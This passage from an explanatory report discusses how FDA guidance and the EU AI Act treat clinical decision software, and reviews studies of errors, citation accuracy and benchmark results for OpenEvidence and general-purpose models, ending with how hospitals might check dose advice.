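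Two FDA examples show how much the independent-review condition depends on provenance. Both are tools that rank drugs by the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool is exempt. It explains how it selected the studies, identifies their full reports, summarises the strength of each and points out those that best match the patient. It also shows the drugs' label warnings.

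The other tool ranks treatments for depression, and the FDA considers it a device. It doesn't give the doctor the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. Losing the link between a fact and its paper could therefore change the legal status of a tool that uses the fact.

Whether software is exempt also depends on the type of input. For example, if a doctor enters a lung cancer patient's result from an FDA-authorised test for mutations in the gene EGFR, software that lists the approved drugs for that result can be exempt. But software that recommends drugs from the file of variants produced by a DNA sequencing system is a device, because the FDA treats that file as a pattern from a signal.

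Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the independent-review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The FDA also warns of automation bias, including cases where a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. A drug interaction missing from the software's data could lead to this kind of error. Software that advises patients directly can't use the exemption.

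The guidance isn't binding, and it sets no maximum error rate for the facts behind a recommendation. The FDA expects software to use well-understood, accepted sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, but it doesn't explain how developers should verify facts that software has extracted from those studies. The independent-review condition depends on whether a doctor could check the evidence, so a tool can meet it even if few doctors do.

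The latest changes leave more responsibility with the makers of these tools. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte says the January revision lets more products reach the market without FDA review.

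The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage the quality of their data, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices. EU device law continues to apply to medical devices in the meantime.

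The Act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, so a graph that only helps a laboratory choose experiments would generally be outside it. Its data-quality rules cover the data used to train, validate and test a system. They may not cover a knowledge graph that a finished system only retrieves facts from, although an error in the graph could affect a patient just as much.

### Tools that answer clinicians directly

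When a clinician asks OpenEvidence a question, it searches the literature and writes an answer. No curator can check the answer before the clinician sees it, so the clinician is its first and perhaps only reviewer. The company says almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use the tool, according to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026).

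Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and examined both its answers and its summaries of the papers it cited. Its dosing recommendations for a heart medication contained mistakes, including a dangerously high dose. For a question about managing miscarriage, it summarised research that didn't apply.

These examples show that serious mistakes can happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary use, because researchers chose the questions. The university announced the results on 8 September 2026, but the paper was out by mid-June, when a Wisconsin library association congratulated its authors in WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026). Bergsbaken advises clinicians to use AI tools alongside other resources.

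Incorrect doses and studies that don't apply to the patient need different safeguards. Software can compare a recommended dose with the range on the drug's official label and flag any dose outside it. Checking whether a study applies to a particular patient is harder to automate, so the clinician needs to see who took part in the study, what treatment they received and what outcome the researchers measured.

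OpenEvidence released three new models on the day of the university's announcement, so the results are for an earlier version. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. However, a model can answer every exam question correctly and still misdescribe a paper.

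Invented citations don't seem to be the main problem. Lotan and colleagues confirmed no fabricated references among the 4,979, though three abstracts had attribution errors. They checked whether the references existed, not whether they supported the tool's claims, and the miscarriage answer shows that a real paper can still be the wrong evidence.

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, similarly found that the tool avoided fabricated citations and did best on structured questions covered by clinical guidelines. Its accuracy varied in complex cases, where doctors may most want help. Wood and colleagues write that tools make fewer errors when they retrieve papers before answering, but that developers still can't ensure every answer is correct.

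Comparisons of medical AI tools with general-purpose models have produced conflicting results. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which the general models did better. In realistic healthcare scenarios, GPT scored 88.0%, Claude 77.0% and the medical tool OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians.

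In a preprint by another team, physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general models on five measures, including accuracy and source quality. The test used more than 600 questions that OpenEvidence supplied from its own users. In the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), lead author Jean Feng says the choice of questions is one possible reason for the opposing results. Questions from actual users are realistic, but an independent team should draw the sample.

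Commercial interests also affect the evidence on drug doses. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) describes research by Doximity, a company that sells clinical AI. Doximity found frequent dose errors in general-purpose models and better results from its own dose-checking tool. The errors may well be real, but the company had a clear interest in finding them.

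A hospital could run its own test by having pharmacists judge a random sample of the answers its clinicians receive, without telling the pharmacists which tool wrote them. Even if they found no dangerous errors in 300 answers, the true rate could be as high as 1%, or 10,000 per million. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* page says the tool is used in millions of consultations a month. Sampling alone therefore can't make dose advice safe at this scale, so software should also check every recommended dose against the drug's label before the clinician sees it.
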